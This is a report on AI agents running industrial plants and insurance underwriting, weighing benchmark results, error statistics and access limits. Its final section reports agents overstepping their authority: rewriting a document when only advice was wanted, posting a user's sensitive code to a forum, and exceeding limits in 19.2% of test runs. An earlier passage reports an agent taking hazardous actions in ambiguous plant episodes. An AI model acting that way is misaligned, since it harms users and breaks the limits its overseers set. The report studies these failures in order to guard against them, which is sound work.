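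The Idaho laboratory says that nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments. Someone was almost certainly in the control room, though, since US licensing rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor. In project slides, Chatzidakis (2025), who leads the Purdue work, describes the goal as "semi-autonomous control" and lists three licensed operators on the team, including himself.

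All the public evidence comes from the researchers and their institutions. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) relies on their report. The laboratory called the test a first without qualification, while *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) limits the claim to the United States. The announcement omits how long the learned controller ran and whether it held the power more steadily than the ordinary loop had. The test is good evidence that a remote learned controller can adjust a real reactor, at least through a weak auxiliary rod, but it provides no evidence that reinforcement learning does this better than PID.

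### Learned controllers in a Saudi gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili facility is a gas plant, not a power station, but it is the clearest industrial example in this report of learned controllers directly running a large process. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated agents, all trained by reinforcement learning, control acid gas removal there.

Removing acid gases from natural gas resembles running a power plant in that adjusting one part of the process disturbs the others. A liquid containing amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the natural gas, and steam then heats the liquid to drive these gases out so the plant can reuse it. Too little steam leaves some acid gas in the liquid, which then absorbs less on the next pass, while too much steam wastes energy. Pumping more liquid around also removes more acid gas, but the plant then has more liquid to heat. Separate PID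 loops on each valve cannot find the cheapest combination of steam and liquid flow on their own, so operators usually leave a safety margin and use more steam than they need. Several controllers that learn together may be able to reduce that margin.

According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa tested the agents' reliability in the simulator before connecting them, then extended their control in three phases until they covered the core of the process. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports Yokogawa's claim that the agents can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

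OGN's *Aramco, Yokogawa deploy AI agents at gas plant* lists "less manual operator intervention" among the early results, which suggests that operators still stepped in from time to time. The companies were still evaluating the system when they announced its savings in steam and amine. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant*, describes these savings as reductions since installation, but a before-and-after comparison can also reflect changes in the weather, the incoming gas or the plant's workload. Switching the agents on and off in alternate weeks would better isolate their effect.

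### What most plants use AI for

Few power plants resemble any of these cases. US nuclear plants use AI mainly for documents and defect reports. The utility Exelon, for example, trained a language model on past incident reports to identify how equipment fails, according to Theos and colleagues. An error in this work could delay a repair but cannot move a control rod. A learned controller would also have less to improve, because most US reactors run at or near full power for months at a time.

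Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports that a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy is using AI at national laboratories to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork.

In plants that burn fuel, most AI tools advise operators or optimise one part of the process. Emerson's agents advise operators, as does much of Shanghai Electric's (2026) gas turbine platform, which uses data from more than 60 units to monitor performance, warn of faults and support decisions about repairs.

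Combustion is the usual target for optimisation. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *关于拟提名2025年度天津市科学技术奖项目的公示* (2025), a notice of award nominations, describes a system at a coal plant in Tianjin that maps temperatures across the furnace within milliseconds and adjusts combustion within three seconds. The claimed saving is 2.74 grams of coal per kilowatt-hour, a little under 1% of the 300 or so grams that coal plants typically burn, which is still worth a good deal to a plant that burns a million tonnes a year. However, the figure comes from a prize application, and the notice does not explain how it was measured. Similar products are reaching plants that burn household waste, which varies far more than coal. CECEP's *CNEPG Develops AI Combustion System for Waste Incineration* (2026) announces that one of the group's companies has put such a system on sale.

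Unattended power plants are much older than AI agents. Utilities have operated small hydroelectric stations from distant control rooms for decades, using ordinary control loops and scripted startups and sending a technician when something breaks. Many wind and solar farms work this way too. Chatzidakis told Tomorrow's World Today that staff hundreds or thousands of miles away might one day monitor several small reactors at once, which would reduce the cost of running them. Reactors are harder to run remotely than hydroelectric stations because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction has ended, whereas a hydroelectric turbine stops when its water supply is closed.

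## Errors in automated underwriting

An underwriting agent can misread a fact, apply the wrong rule, or decide a case without enough information in the file. None of the insurers discussed so far appears to have published how often these errors occur in live use. The best public evidence comes from tests on fictional or curated applications, with a reference answer for each case.

### The UNDERWRITE benchmark

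*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on 300 tasks at a fictional insurer. The researchers built the test, called UNDERWRITE, with professional underwriters. They work at Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI models.

Each model assisted an underwriter played by another language model. The underwriter might ask whether a business was within the insurer's appetite, which industry code fitted it, whether it counted as a small business, what limit or deductible to offer, or which other products to suggest. The underwriter gave at most two facts per reply, so the assistant had to ask useful questions.

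Some tasks required a long chain of look-ups. To decide whether an applicant was a small business, a model needed the applicant's 2012 industry code but could directly look up only the 2022 code. It had to convert the code using two other tables, find out whether the official threshold was based on staff or revenue, and then ask the underwriter for that figure. Several tools also overlapped, and their descriptions included no guidance on how to choose between them.

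The share of correct answers ranged from 30%, for Qwen3 235B and GPT OSS 120B, to about 90%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score is 90.3% in the paper's table but 88.3% in its text. Either way, roughly one answer in ten was wrong. The difference is also within the possible marking error, since a language model marked the answers and agreed with a human expert on just over 95% of a sample.

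The fictional insurer sold six products. When asked what else to offer an applicant, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano responded in 58–66% of cases with products the insurer did not sell. These were all common elsewhere in the industry, so the models probably relied on general knowledge of insurance instead of following the insurer's guidelines. The three most accurate models rarely made this mistake.

Unusual company rules caused errors more generally. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly 100% accurate when the correct answer was unsurprising, but only 66% accurate when it was most surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. An insurer with unconventional rules can therefore expect a higher error rate than the model's average, at least from smaller models.

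The models made at least one faulty tool call, such as a database query that failed to run, in 32% of conversations. These faults were only weakly related to whether the final answer was correct, because the better models often read the error message and tried again. The count includes only calls that produced an error message, so it would miss a query that ran without error on the wrong year's table, a mistake that would probably do more harm.

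UNDERWRITE tested assistants, not unattended agents. An underwriter may notice a wrong industry code from an assistant, but an unattended agent would use it to price the policy. The test does not show how many of the errors a real underwriter would catch.

Newer models have since taken the test. On Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, *SnorkelUnderwrite*, GPT-5.4 ranks first with 91%, only slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company has replaced the test with a harder one, in which models must make auditable decisions from incomplete evidence scattered across several places. In Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, Grok 4.7 leads on the new test with 30.5% of tasks correct on the first attempt. Because the tests differ, the lower score does not mean that the models have become worse.

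General ability also seems to be a poor predictor of results on the new test. Nemotron 3 Ultra comes third with 30.0%, although it ranks last of the 14 models in Snorkel AI's overall index of digital work. The test is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check what the failures were.

### Deciding without the facts

An experiment at Brigham Young University comes closer to unattended underwriting. For *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) created 635 fictional applications from 127 types of small business and a 143-page guidebook of underwriting rules. The software had to accept each application, reject it or refer it to a person, without an underwriter's help.

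The study compared prompting a language model once with using a workflow of three agents. The first agent makes an initial decision and passes on anything unclear. The second looks for the missing rule or fact, including in simulated outside data. The third checks whether the decision requires combining facts, such as calculating the area of a shop's grocery section from its total floor space. The table shows the share of correct decisions with GPT-5.2.

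| Type of application | Correct decision | Single prompt | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | Accept | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | Reject | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| Facts need combining | Accept or reject | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact is in outside data | Depends on the fact | 80.3% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact is nowhere | Refer to a person | 56.7% | 84.3% |

The last row matters most for unattended use. When the decisive fact could not be found, the single prompt still accepted or rejected 55 of the 127 applications, compared with 20 for the three agents. The three-agent workflow improved the results more than a better model did. With GPT-4o mini, a much weaker and cheaper model, the three agents got 85.1% of all decisions right, compared with 86.5% with GPT-5.2.

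The overall figure depends on the mix of applications. Each of the five types made up a fifth of the test. If 80% of an insurer's real applications met every rule and the other four types made up 5% each, the same three agents would be right 96.6% of the time (0.8 × 100 + 0.05 × (81.9 + 78.0 + 88.2 + 84.3)), but they would still get about one in six applications of the other four types wrong. The published scores also combine two kinds of error, because an application that breaks a rule counts as wrong whether the agents accept it or refer it to an underwriter. Accepting it could leave the insurer with a claim to pay, while referring it takes an underwriter a few minutes.

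The experiment did not cover pricing, and evidence from insurance claims suggests that pricing could add many more errors. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on claims and found that they correctly decided whether to pay in 74–80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48–73%.

### Identical applications, different answers

An accuracy of 90% can describe two very different agents. One gets the same 90% of tasks right every time and the other 10% wrong every time. The other has a 90% chance of success on every task, each time it tries. A measure called pass^k distinguishes them. It is the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all of k separate attempts:

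pass^k = the average, over all tasks, of (chance of success on the task)^k

With four attempts, the first agent scores 90%. The second scores 0.9^4, or about 66%.

Dsouza and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to four times on each task and found that scores dropped by roughly 20% when every run had to succeed. That would leave Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 70%, close to the 66% or so expected if its errors were random. GPT-5, which averaged 83.3%, would fall to about 65%. Random errors would have reduced it to 48% (0.833^4), so GPT-5 probably failed some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

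An underwriting agent can treat identical applicants differently. Suppose two identical bakeries apply on the same night, both qualify, and the agent accepts each independently with a probability of 90%. The chance that only one gets a policy is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. An insurer that measures only average accuracy would not detect this.

Brokers can also exploit an agent that may decide differently each time it sees the same submission. If the agent wrongly accepts a particular bad risk one time in ten, a broker who submits it five times has a 41% chance of getting it accepted (1 − 0.9^5). An insurer can prevent this if it anticipates the problem and checks for repeat submissions.

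Making the agent more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Engineers can reduce the randomness of a language model's output, as Richardson and colleagues did in their tests, but a model that misreads a guideline will then misread it every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of contracts, warns that repeated wrong answers also count as consistent. In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to known mistakes. This pattern appeared between models, but within any one model, consistency did not predict which topics it would get wrong.

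### A critic built on the same model

One way to reduce errors is to have a second agent criticise the first. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tested this on 500 cases from a Snorkel AI dataset. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first analysed the application and recommended binding, declining or referring it. The critic, told to act as a sceptical reviewer, checked each stated fact against the application and guidelines, and tried at least one hypothetical scenario. The first agent then revised its recommendation once, and a human underwriter made the final decision.

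| Result | First agent alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 8% | 4% |
| Cases containing unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky cases it would have bound | 18 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Cases missing a risk factor | 35% | 12% |
| Typical processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

The critic helped most with complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%. One restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol but attached a menu with a full bar. The first agent recommended standard rates, and the critic pointed out the contradiction.

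These results are promising, but the 500 cases came from a curated dataset, and Roy and Singh describe the figures as upper limits on what an insurer could expect in practice. Once the critic was in place, they found no invented facts serious enough to change a decision, but finding none in 500 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The comparison with people is also weak, because the study scores human underwriters as 100% correct by definition.

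The critic reduced wrong recommendations from 8% to 4%, a smaller drop than expected from its performance on issues overall. It caught 87% of genuine issues, and the first agent successfully corrected 91% of the issues flagged. If those rates had applied equally to wrong recommendations, they would have fallen to about 1.7%. Some wrong recommendations may have been harder for the critic to spot than isolated factual errors, and some of its false alarms may have turned correct recommendations into wrong ones.

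In one case, neither agent fully recognised that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule. A critic can find a contradiction between a form and a menu because it has both documents, but it is much less likely to find a mistake that it also makes. Both agents in this system also received guideline excerpts from the same search. If the search fails to return the clause about daycares, the first agent will not apply it and the critic will not notice the omission.

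Using a different model as the critic may help less than hoped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised model called Jev on scoring text against set criteria, a task unrelated to insurance. Language models gave 252 verdicts on 84 of Jev's most confident errors, and 242 of those verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The sample was deliberately extreme. Across all of Jev's errors on the same kinds of task, the excess over chance was between about 9 and 34 percentage points, and some of Jev's "errors" were on questions where human raters also disagreed. Even so, agreement between two models is less reassuring than agreement between two independent checks.

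### How errors accumulate across a portfolio

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 underwriting decisions with an error rate of 2%. The expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The actual number may differ, and the likely size of the difference depends on whether the errors are independent.

Let n be the number of decisions, p the error rate, and ρ (rho) the correlation between errors in any two decisions. Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Each decision also forms a pair with the n − 1 others, and every such pairing adds ρ × p(1 − p). Adding these up gives:

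variance = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 196. The standard deviation is then 14, so the insurer would usually see between about 170 and 230 errors. A correlation of just 0.01 multiplies the variance by 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, and raises the standard deviation to about 141. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to notice between two files, but it has a large effect on the total because 10,000 files form about 50 million pairs.

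The correlation of 0.01 is an assumption, but a simple scenario can produce it. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the agent misinterprets a guideline on wiring, and that 4% of its decisions are wrong if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The average error rate is then 2%, and the correlation is about 0.01. The insurer will have either about 100 errors or about 400, without knowing which, and not the 200 that the average suggests.

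Errors in automated underwriting can be correlated because every decision may depend on the same language model, guidelines and search software. A flaw in any of these affects every similar application. In UNDERWRITE, for example, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano invented products in more than half of the relevant tasks. A model update could also introduce a new error into every later decision.

Human underwriters also share guidelines and may share mistakes, but part of their error is personal. If 50 underwriters handled 200 files each, one underwriter's blind spot would affect at most 200 files. If a correlation of 0.01 applied only within each person's own files, the standard deviation would be about 24 instead of 141.

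Independent errors average out, so an insurer's error rate becomes more predictable as it makes more decisions. Correlation between errors limits this effect. With an average error rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the error rate never falls below about 1.4 percentage points, however many decisions the agent makes. Insurers rely on averaging to predict claims, so a shared error makes claims harder to predict. Once someone finds a shared error, however, a single correction can fix every future decision, and the insurer can search its records for the policies already affected.

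### Why claims reveal errors late

Insurers can take a long time to detect a bad agent from claims, as the earlier bakery example shows. Each bakery had a 2.5% chance of a claim in a year, so 10,000 such policies would produce about 250 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 16 from chance alone. If the agent should have refused 200 of these policies, and those 200 were twice as likely to produce a claim, they would add only five claims a year. That increase is well within the normal variation, so it would give the insurer no reason to suspect a problem.

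If nothing else changed, the extra claims would take nearly 40 years to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. With 400 wrongly accepted policies, it would still take about ten years. Prices, weather and the mix of customers change much sooner than that, which makes the extra claims even harder to detect. Some liability claims also arrive years after the policy has ended.

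A large loss, such as a fire at a bakery that stored fireworks in the back room, might lead someone to review the application sooner. But a single fire may look like bad luck, and the agent could keep accepting similar businesses in the meantime. Roy and Singh used a much faster check, comparing the agent's decisions with those of experienced underwriters. They did not measure the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums), and they recommend long-term trials to test whether more accurate decisions make underwriting more profitable.

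### Discrimination through proxies

An agent can also make errors that mainly affect one group of people. Removing ethnicity from an application does not prevent this, because other information, such as location, an owner's name or the wording of a covering letter, may act as a proxy for it.

Suppose an insurer receives equal numbers of applications from two districts with identical risks. In the first, 80% of business owners belong to an ethnic minority, and in the second, 20% do. If the agent refuses 10% of applications from the first district and 4% from the second, it will refuse 8.8% of minority owners (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) and 5.2% of the others, even though it never had information about anyone's ethnicity.

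Cases are harder to judge when the proxy also predicts losses. If the first district does have more fires, the insurer has a reason to charge more there, but people disagree about how much of the difference is fair, and the law varies from place to place. An actuary can list the variables in a conventional pricing model and test what each one contributes. It is harder to isolate what influenced a language model's decision, because the model reads whole documents instead of a fixed set of variables.

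An insurer can test an underwriting agent for discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ in a single detail, such as the owner's name, and comparing the decisions. If the detail is the owner's stated ethnicity, the test covers only direct discrimination, and an agent could pass it while still treating applicants with some names or postcodes worse. Telling the agent to ignore ethnicity might not prevent it from discriminating by postcode, because it can use a postcode without any mention of ethnicity. Paired tests work less well for location, because changing the address can also change the real risk.

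Roy and Singh recommend fairness audits before any live use and warn that grounding an agent in the insurer's guidelines reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it. Neither they nor Dsouza and colleagues report whether errors in their tests affected some groups more than others.

Average accuracy does not show whether errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 applications, and that one group accounts for 500 of the applications and half of the errors. The agent is right 98% of the time overall, but it gets one in five applications from that group wrong, compared with about one in a hundred of the rest.

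## Errors in automated plant control

Control errors usually show up sooner than underwriting errors, unless the sensor that should reveal them is faulty. In that case, a controller can damage the plant while every reading on the screen looks normal.

### When a sensor drifts

Suppose a controller holds the steam entering a turbine at 540 °C, and the temperature sensor starts to read low by an error that grows by one degree each week. The integral term in the PID formula keeps correcting until the reading equals the setpoint, so the true temperature settles at 540 − b, where b is the sensor's error (the reading minus the true temperature).

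| Weeks of drift | Sensor error (b) | Temperature on the display | True temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 540 °C | 540 °C |
| 5 | −5 °C | 540 °C | 545 °C |
| 10 | −10 °C | 540 °C | 550 °C |

If a steam temperature sensor reads 10 °C low, a controller set to hold the steam at 540 °C will heat it to 550 °C, while the display still shows 540 °C. Without that adjustment, the display would have fallen to 530 °C, which an operator might have noticed. A high-temperature alarm that uses the same sensor does not go off. Hotter steam wears out pipes and blades faster, so the first visible sign of the fault may be a crack found at an inspection.

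Other measurements in the plant could reveal the drift. If the plant cools the steam by spraying water into it, the controller will be using less water than it did ten weeks earlier at the same load. A second temperature sensor would read 550 °C. But healthy sensors also disagree. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an uncertainty of ±1 °C for the fluid temperature sensors and ±5% for the flow meters on a test loop that uses electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Two such temperature sensors could differ by 2 °C with nothing wrong, so an alarm on the difference between them has to allow for that and may miss the first few weeks of drift.

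RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested whether AI agents would notice a humidity sensor that gradually began to give false readings. The agents monitored a simulated timber-drying kiln at a sawmill. They were supposed to diagnose faults and could request actions within preset limits. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports that none of the AI models identified the fault, and that the false readings led to damaged timber without setting off an alarm.

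The magazine does not name the models or say how many runs there were, and RISE does not seem to have published its own account. It is therefore unclear whether the models or the information they had caused the failure. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. If the faulty sensor was the agents' only source of humidity data, even an experienced kiln operator might have missed the drift on the same screen. If the agents could also look up something like the timber's weight, the failure counts against the models. The simulation presumably also left out the workers who handle the boards and might spot cracks before the next batch.

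RISE responds by adding descriptions to the data, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system. Such descriptions should help an agent recognise an implausible reading. They would not have exposed the drifting steam sensor alone, because 540 °C is what the display should show. An agent would also need to know how the readings relate, for example how much cooling water the plant normally uses at a given load.

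The work is part of OTTO, a project funded by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. According to Vinnova's page *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the project has 11.8 million kronor and runs until April 2029. It includes pilots in real industrial environments, which could provide better evidence than the kiln.

### Choosing the wrong response to a fault

An agent that knows about a fault still has to respond correctly. When a low-water alarm sounds on a boiler, the cause may be a leak, a weak pump or a broken gauge. Adding water makes sense for a leak or a weak pump, at least for a while. If the gauge is broken, the extra water may overfill the boiler, reach the turbine and damage its blades.

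Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested fault recovery on two simulated processes, a laboratory mixing unit with four tanks and a PID-controlled chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. Conventional software detects and identifies the fault. A language model then picks the operating state that the process should move to, and a second call to the model picks the pumps and valves to switch on or the setpoints to change. A simulator tests the proposal, and fixed rules reject it if it breaks a limit. After a rejection, the model receives feedback and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, a simpler fallback takes over.

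The researchers used two small OpenAI models that were already old in 2026, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, because speed and cost matter in a plant. They ran each fault ten times with each model.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: failed pump, blockage or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
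| Reactor: deposits that block heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

GPT-4o-mini failed in two ways on the mixing unit. With the weakened pump, it chose a suitable plan but also switched on the main pump, which the plan did not call for. With the faulty sensor, it sent liquid through a bypass although the normal route still worked. Neither model left out a pump or valve that its plan required, so every wrong command was an extra one. A check that only confirms that an agent has taken all the necessary steps would have missed these errors.

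Feedback corrected only some mistakes. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections before it found safe setpoints, which it did every time. GPT-4o-mini failed in all six runs where its first proposal was rejected, mostly because it repeated proposals that did not bring the reactor back under control. The researchers counted any use of the fallback as a failure of the model, so the fallback may still have kept the reactor running in those runs.

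The study compared the two models with each other, not with a human operator or a conventional recovery program. Engineers could write a fixed response to each of these few faults. Vyas and colleagues argue that a language model becomes useful when a plant has too many combinations to write a response for each, or when engineers want to add equipment without redesigning the controller. A test on two small processes can't show whether this is true.

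The simulation also left out diagnosis, the step at which the agents at RISE failed, because Vyas and colleagues gave their models the fault and its location. The simulator that checked the models' proposals contained the same kinds of fault as the simulated plant, so it could predict each proposal's effect. A real plant has noisy sensors, worn parts and faults that nobody has modelled, and the researchers acknowledge that a simulator cannot test a response to a fault it does not contain.

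### Corrections that arrive too late

GPT-4.1-mini took an average of 33 seconds per run on the mixing unit and 52 seconds on the reactor. Each call to the model took only two or three seconds. Retrieving plant data, simulating the proposals and checking them took up much of the rest.

Whether 52 seconds is too long depends on the process. Deposits build up in a heat exchanger over weeks, so a minute makes no difference. The gas turbine that can change its output by 50 MW a minute could change it by 43 MW in 52 seconds. As at PUR-1, such an agent is far too slow to run the control loop itself. The software on Lim and colleagues' test loop completes about 520 cycles in 52 seconds. Vyas and colleagues consider their agents fast enough for batch processes and for supervising slower controllers, but not for safety functions that must respond in milliseconds.

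A slow agent also works from old information. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) warns that readings and the state of the equipment can change while an agent is still troubleshooting, and that a wrong recommendation can lead to unsafe settings or a badly timed restart. For example, an agent might correctly conclude that a boiler needs more water, but only after an operator has started the spare pump. If the agent then opens another feed valve, it adds water that the boiler no longer needs. Rereading the water level just before acting would prevent this error, but not one in which the level is about to change.

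### Corrections that disturb another part of the plant

In the plant with one gas turbine and one steam turbine, an agent might lower the gas turbine's exhaust temperature to protect its blades. The cooler exhaust makes less steam, so the steam turbine produces less electricity. The controller for total output then burns more fuel, which heats the exhaust again, even though each correction is sensible for the one value its controller has to hold.

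When two controllers react to each other, the strength of their reactions determines whether a disturbance dies away or grows. If each correction causes another one 60% as large, a first change of 10 °C leads to changes of 6, 3.6 and 2.2 °C, and the disturbance dies away. If each correction causes one 10% larger, the changes grow to 11, 12.1 and 13.3 °C and keep growing until some part of the system reaches a limit. Engineers tune ordinary control loops to avoid this growth. An agent that adjusts the setpoints of these loops adds another loop on top of them, and its delay makes the combined system harder to keep stable.

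The right correction may also lie outside the control loop where the problem appears. When deposits blocked heat transfer in the simulated reactor, the temperature controller opened the cooling valve until no more cooling was available, and the reactor still overheated. The successful recovery was to reduce the flow of ingredients, which lowered both the heat from the reaction and the amount produced. In a full plant, the next unit would then have received less material, which might have caused a new problem there, but the simulation ended at the reactor's outlet.

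*Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on language-model agents in manufacturing, argues that existing agents generally know too little about the whole process to coordinate their actions where parts of it depend on each other. Giving an agent more data about neighbouring equipment may help, but the model must then read more before it acts. Vyas and colleagues have not yet tested how success and response time change in larger plants.

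### A language model that moves control rods

A specialised model can avoid some of the problems of a general one. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to change the power of a simulated nuclear reactor. The model has 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It receives a desired power change and writes a rod movement as a string of numbers. A physics simulator then carries out the movement and calculates the resulting power.

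The model first learned what valid rod commands look like, without any information about power, and then learned which commands go with which power changes. Several different rod movements can produce the same change, so the researchers judged the model by the final power level rather than by whether it copied the movement in the training example.

The final power was within 1% of the target in 6.0% of runs when the model was trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92.0% when it was trained on 100,000. The researchers ran 2,000 tests at each training set size, so the model trained on 100,000 examples still missed the 1% band about 160 times, though never by more than 10%. Because both results come from the same model, the improvement shows the value of more training data. It is not evidence that a language model controls a reactor better than PID or model predictive control would.

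The trained model also moved only a single bank, or group, of rods in 95% of runs, even though its training data covered four types of rod movement in balanced proportions. This was probably sensible, since the researchers describe movements that coordinate several banks as brittle. But if that bank jammed, the model would have to rely on the movements it handled least reliably, in a situation that the tests did not include.

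Lee and colleagues also note that each run was a single step under normal conditions, with no sensor faults and no estimate of the model's uncertainty. Real changes in power usually take a series of adjustments, and an error in one affects the starting point of the next. The researchers present the model as a possible component of a system with separate monitoring and protection, not as a safety system.

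The 92% figure therefore applies to conditions like those in the simulator. A reactor can move outside those conditions suddenly, through a fault, or gradually, as its fuel and equipment age. *Beyond Component Testing* cites research in which gradual changes in the data made learned models less accurate after deployment, while the labelled examples needed to detect the decline were often scarce. In a plant, a labelled example would show what the best action would have been, which plants rarely record. The research did not involve agents, but a learned controller would face the same difficulty.

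### Rare dangerous states

Ranking controllers by average performance can put the worse one first. If a plant spends one hour a year in a dangerous state, a controller that makes the wrong decision only in that hour is right 99.99% of the time. A controller that handles that hour correctly but wastes a little fuel in 2% of hours is right only 98% of the time, yet any plant owner should prefer it.

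Agents seem to make more errors in unusual situations. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) tested a Qwen language model in 144 industrial episodes classed as normal, ambiguous or drifting. The model completed every normal episode without attempting anything unsafe. With the weaker of two sets of controls, it completed 11 of the 24 ambiguous episodes and 17 of the 24 drifting ones, and took 16 hazardous actions across the two groups. The stricter set blocked every unsafe action that its rules covered. If ambiguous situations made up 1% of a plant's work and the rest was normal, the agent with weaker controls would complete 99.5% of its tasks but leave more than half of the ambiguous ones unfinished.

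A long record without failures helps less than it might seem to. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs a record so long that a controller with rate r would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

The failure-free record has to be three times as long as the interval the company wants to claim. To claim less than one dangerous failure in 100 years, the company needs 300 years of operation without one. Fifty identical plants could accumulate those 300 years in six, if they all used the same software in similar conditions. A software update arguably restarts the count. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 / r, or 470 years in this example.

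Finding no power error above 10% in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% per run. At that rate, a reactor that changed power ten times a day would have about five such errors a year, even under the simulator's normal conditions. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in ten out of ten trials on most of the faults it was given, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% on each of those faults.

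A thousand simulated copies of a plant, running at normal speed, would accumulate 300 years of operation in less than four months. But the result covers only the states that the simulator reproduces, and an average over simulated years has the same weakness as an average over real ones. Starting the simulation in a dangerous state is usually more informative. If an agent handles a particular emergency correctly in 300 out of 300 varied and independent trials, its failure rate in that emergency is probably below 1%, though the trials don't cover emergencies that nobody thought to simulate.

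There is little experience with AI agents in real plants so far. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* says that production use of industrial agents is limited and mostly involves coordinating work, not controlling machines. In ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania says he knows of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the data network without human approval. He sells network services and was not discussing process control, where closed-loop AI is already in use, as at Fadhili. Still, with so few agents controlling machines, even a record free of accidents would be weak evidence that they are safe. An accident might also be hard to attribute to an agent. In the steam example, investigators would find a cracked pipe and a faulty sensor, and they would need the agent's logs to tell whether it had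 missed a warning.

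## Limits on what an agent can do

Because tests cannot rule out rare dangerous errors, companies also need to limit the damage an agent can do when it makes one. An action may have to pass several checks in turn: the agent's access rights, its authority limit, the permitted range for a setpoint, a validator that tests the proposed action and, in a plant, the safety system. If the agent stops responding, a fallback takes over.

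### Access rights

An agent with read-only access can view data but not change it. In a plant, it might see every temperature but have no account that can enter a setpoint. At an insurer, it might read submissions and save draft quotes but have no account on the system that issues policies.

Removing write access is the most dependable way to limit an agent to giving advice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, includes 52 cases (0.8% of its sample) in which an agent went beyond its role. One user wanted only recommendations, but the agent started rewriting the document, which it could not have done with read-only access. Suppliers do not always make clear whether an agent will only advise or also act. Chemical Processing reports that Schneider Electric, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing plant agents to "recommend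 or initiate corrective actions", although only initiating an action requires write access.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents break limits that exist only in their instructions. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents overstepping, and deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account.

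Agents overstepped their limits in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model and software to 26.6% for the worst, and setting the models to reason for longer made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, but still did so in 14.0% of runs. The tasks recreated situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate in routine work is probably lower. None of the tasks involved plant control. Even so, a written instruction not to do something is a weak substitute for giving the agent an account that lacks permission to do it.

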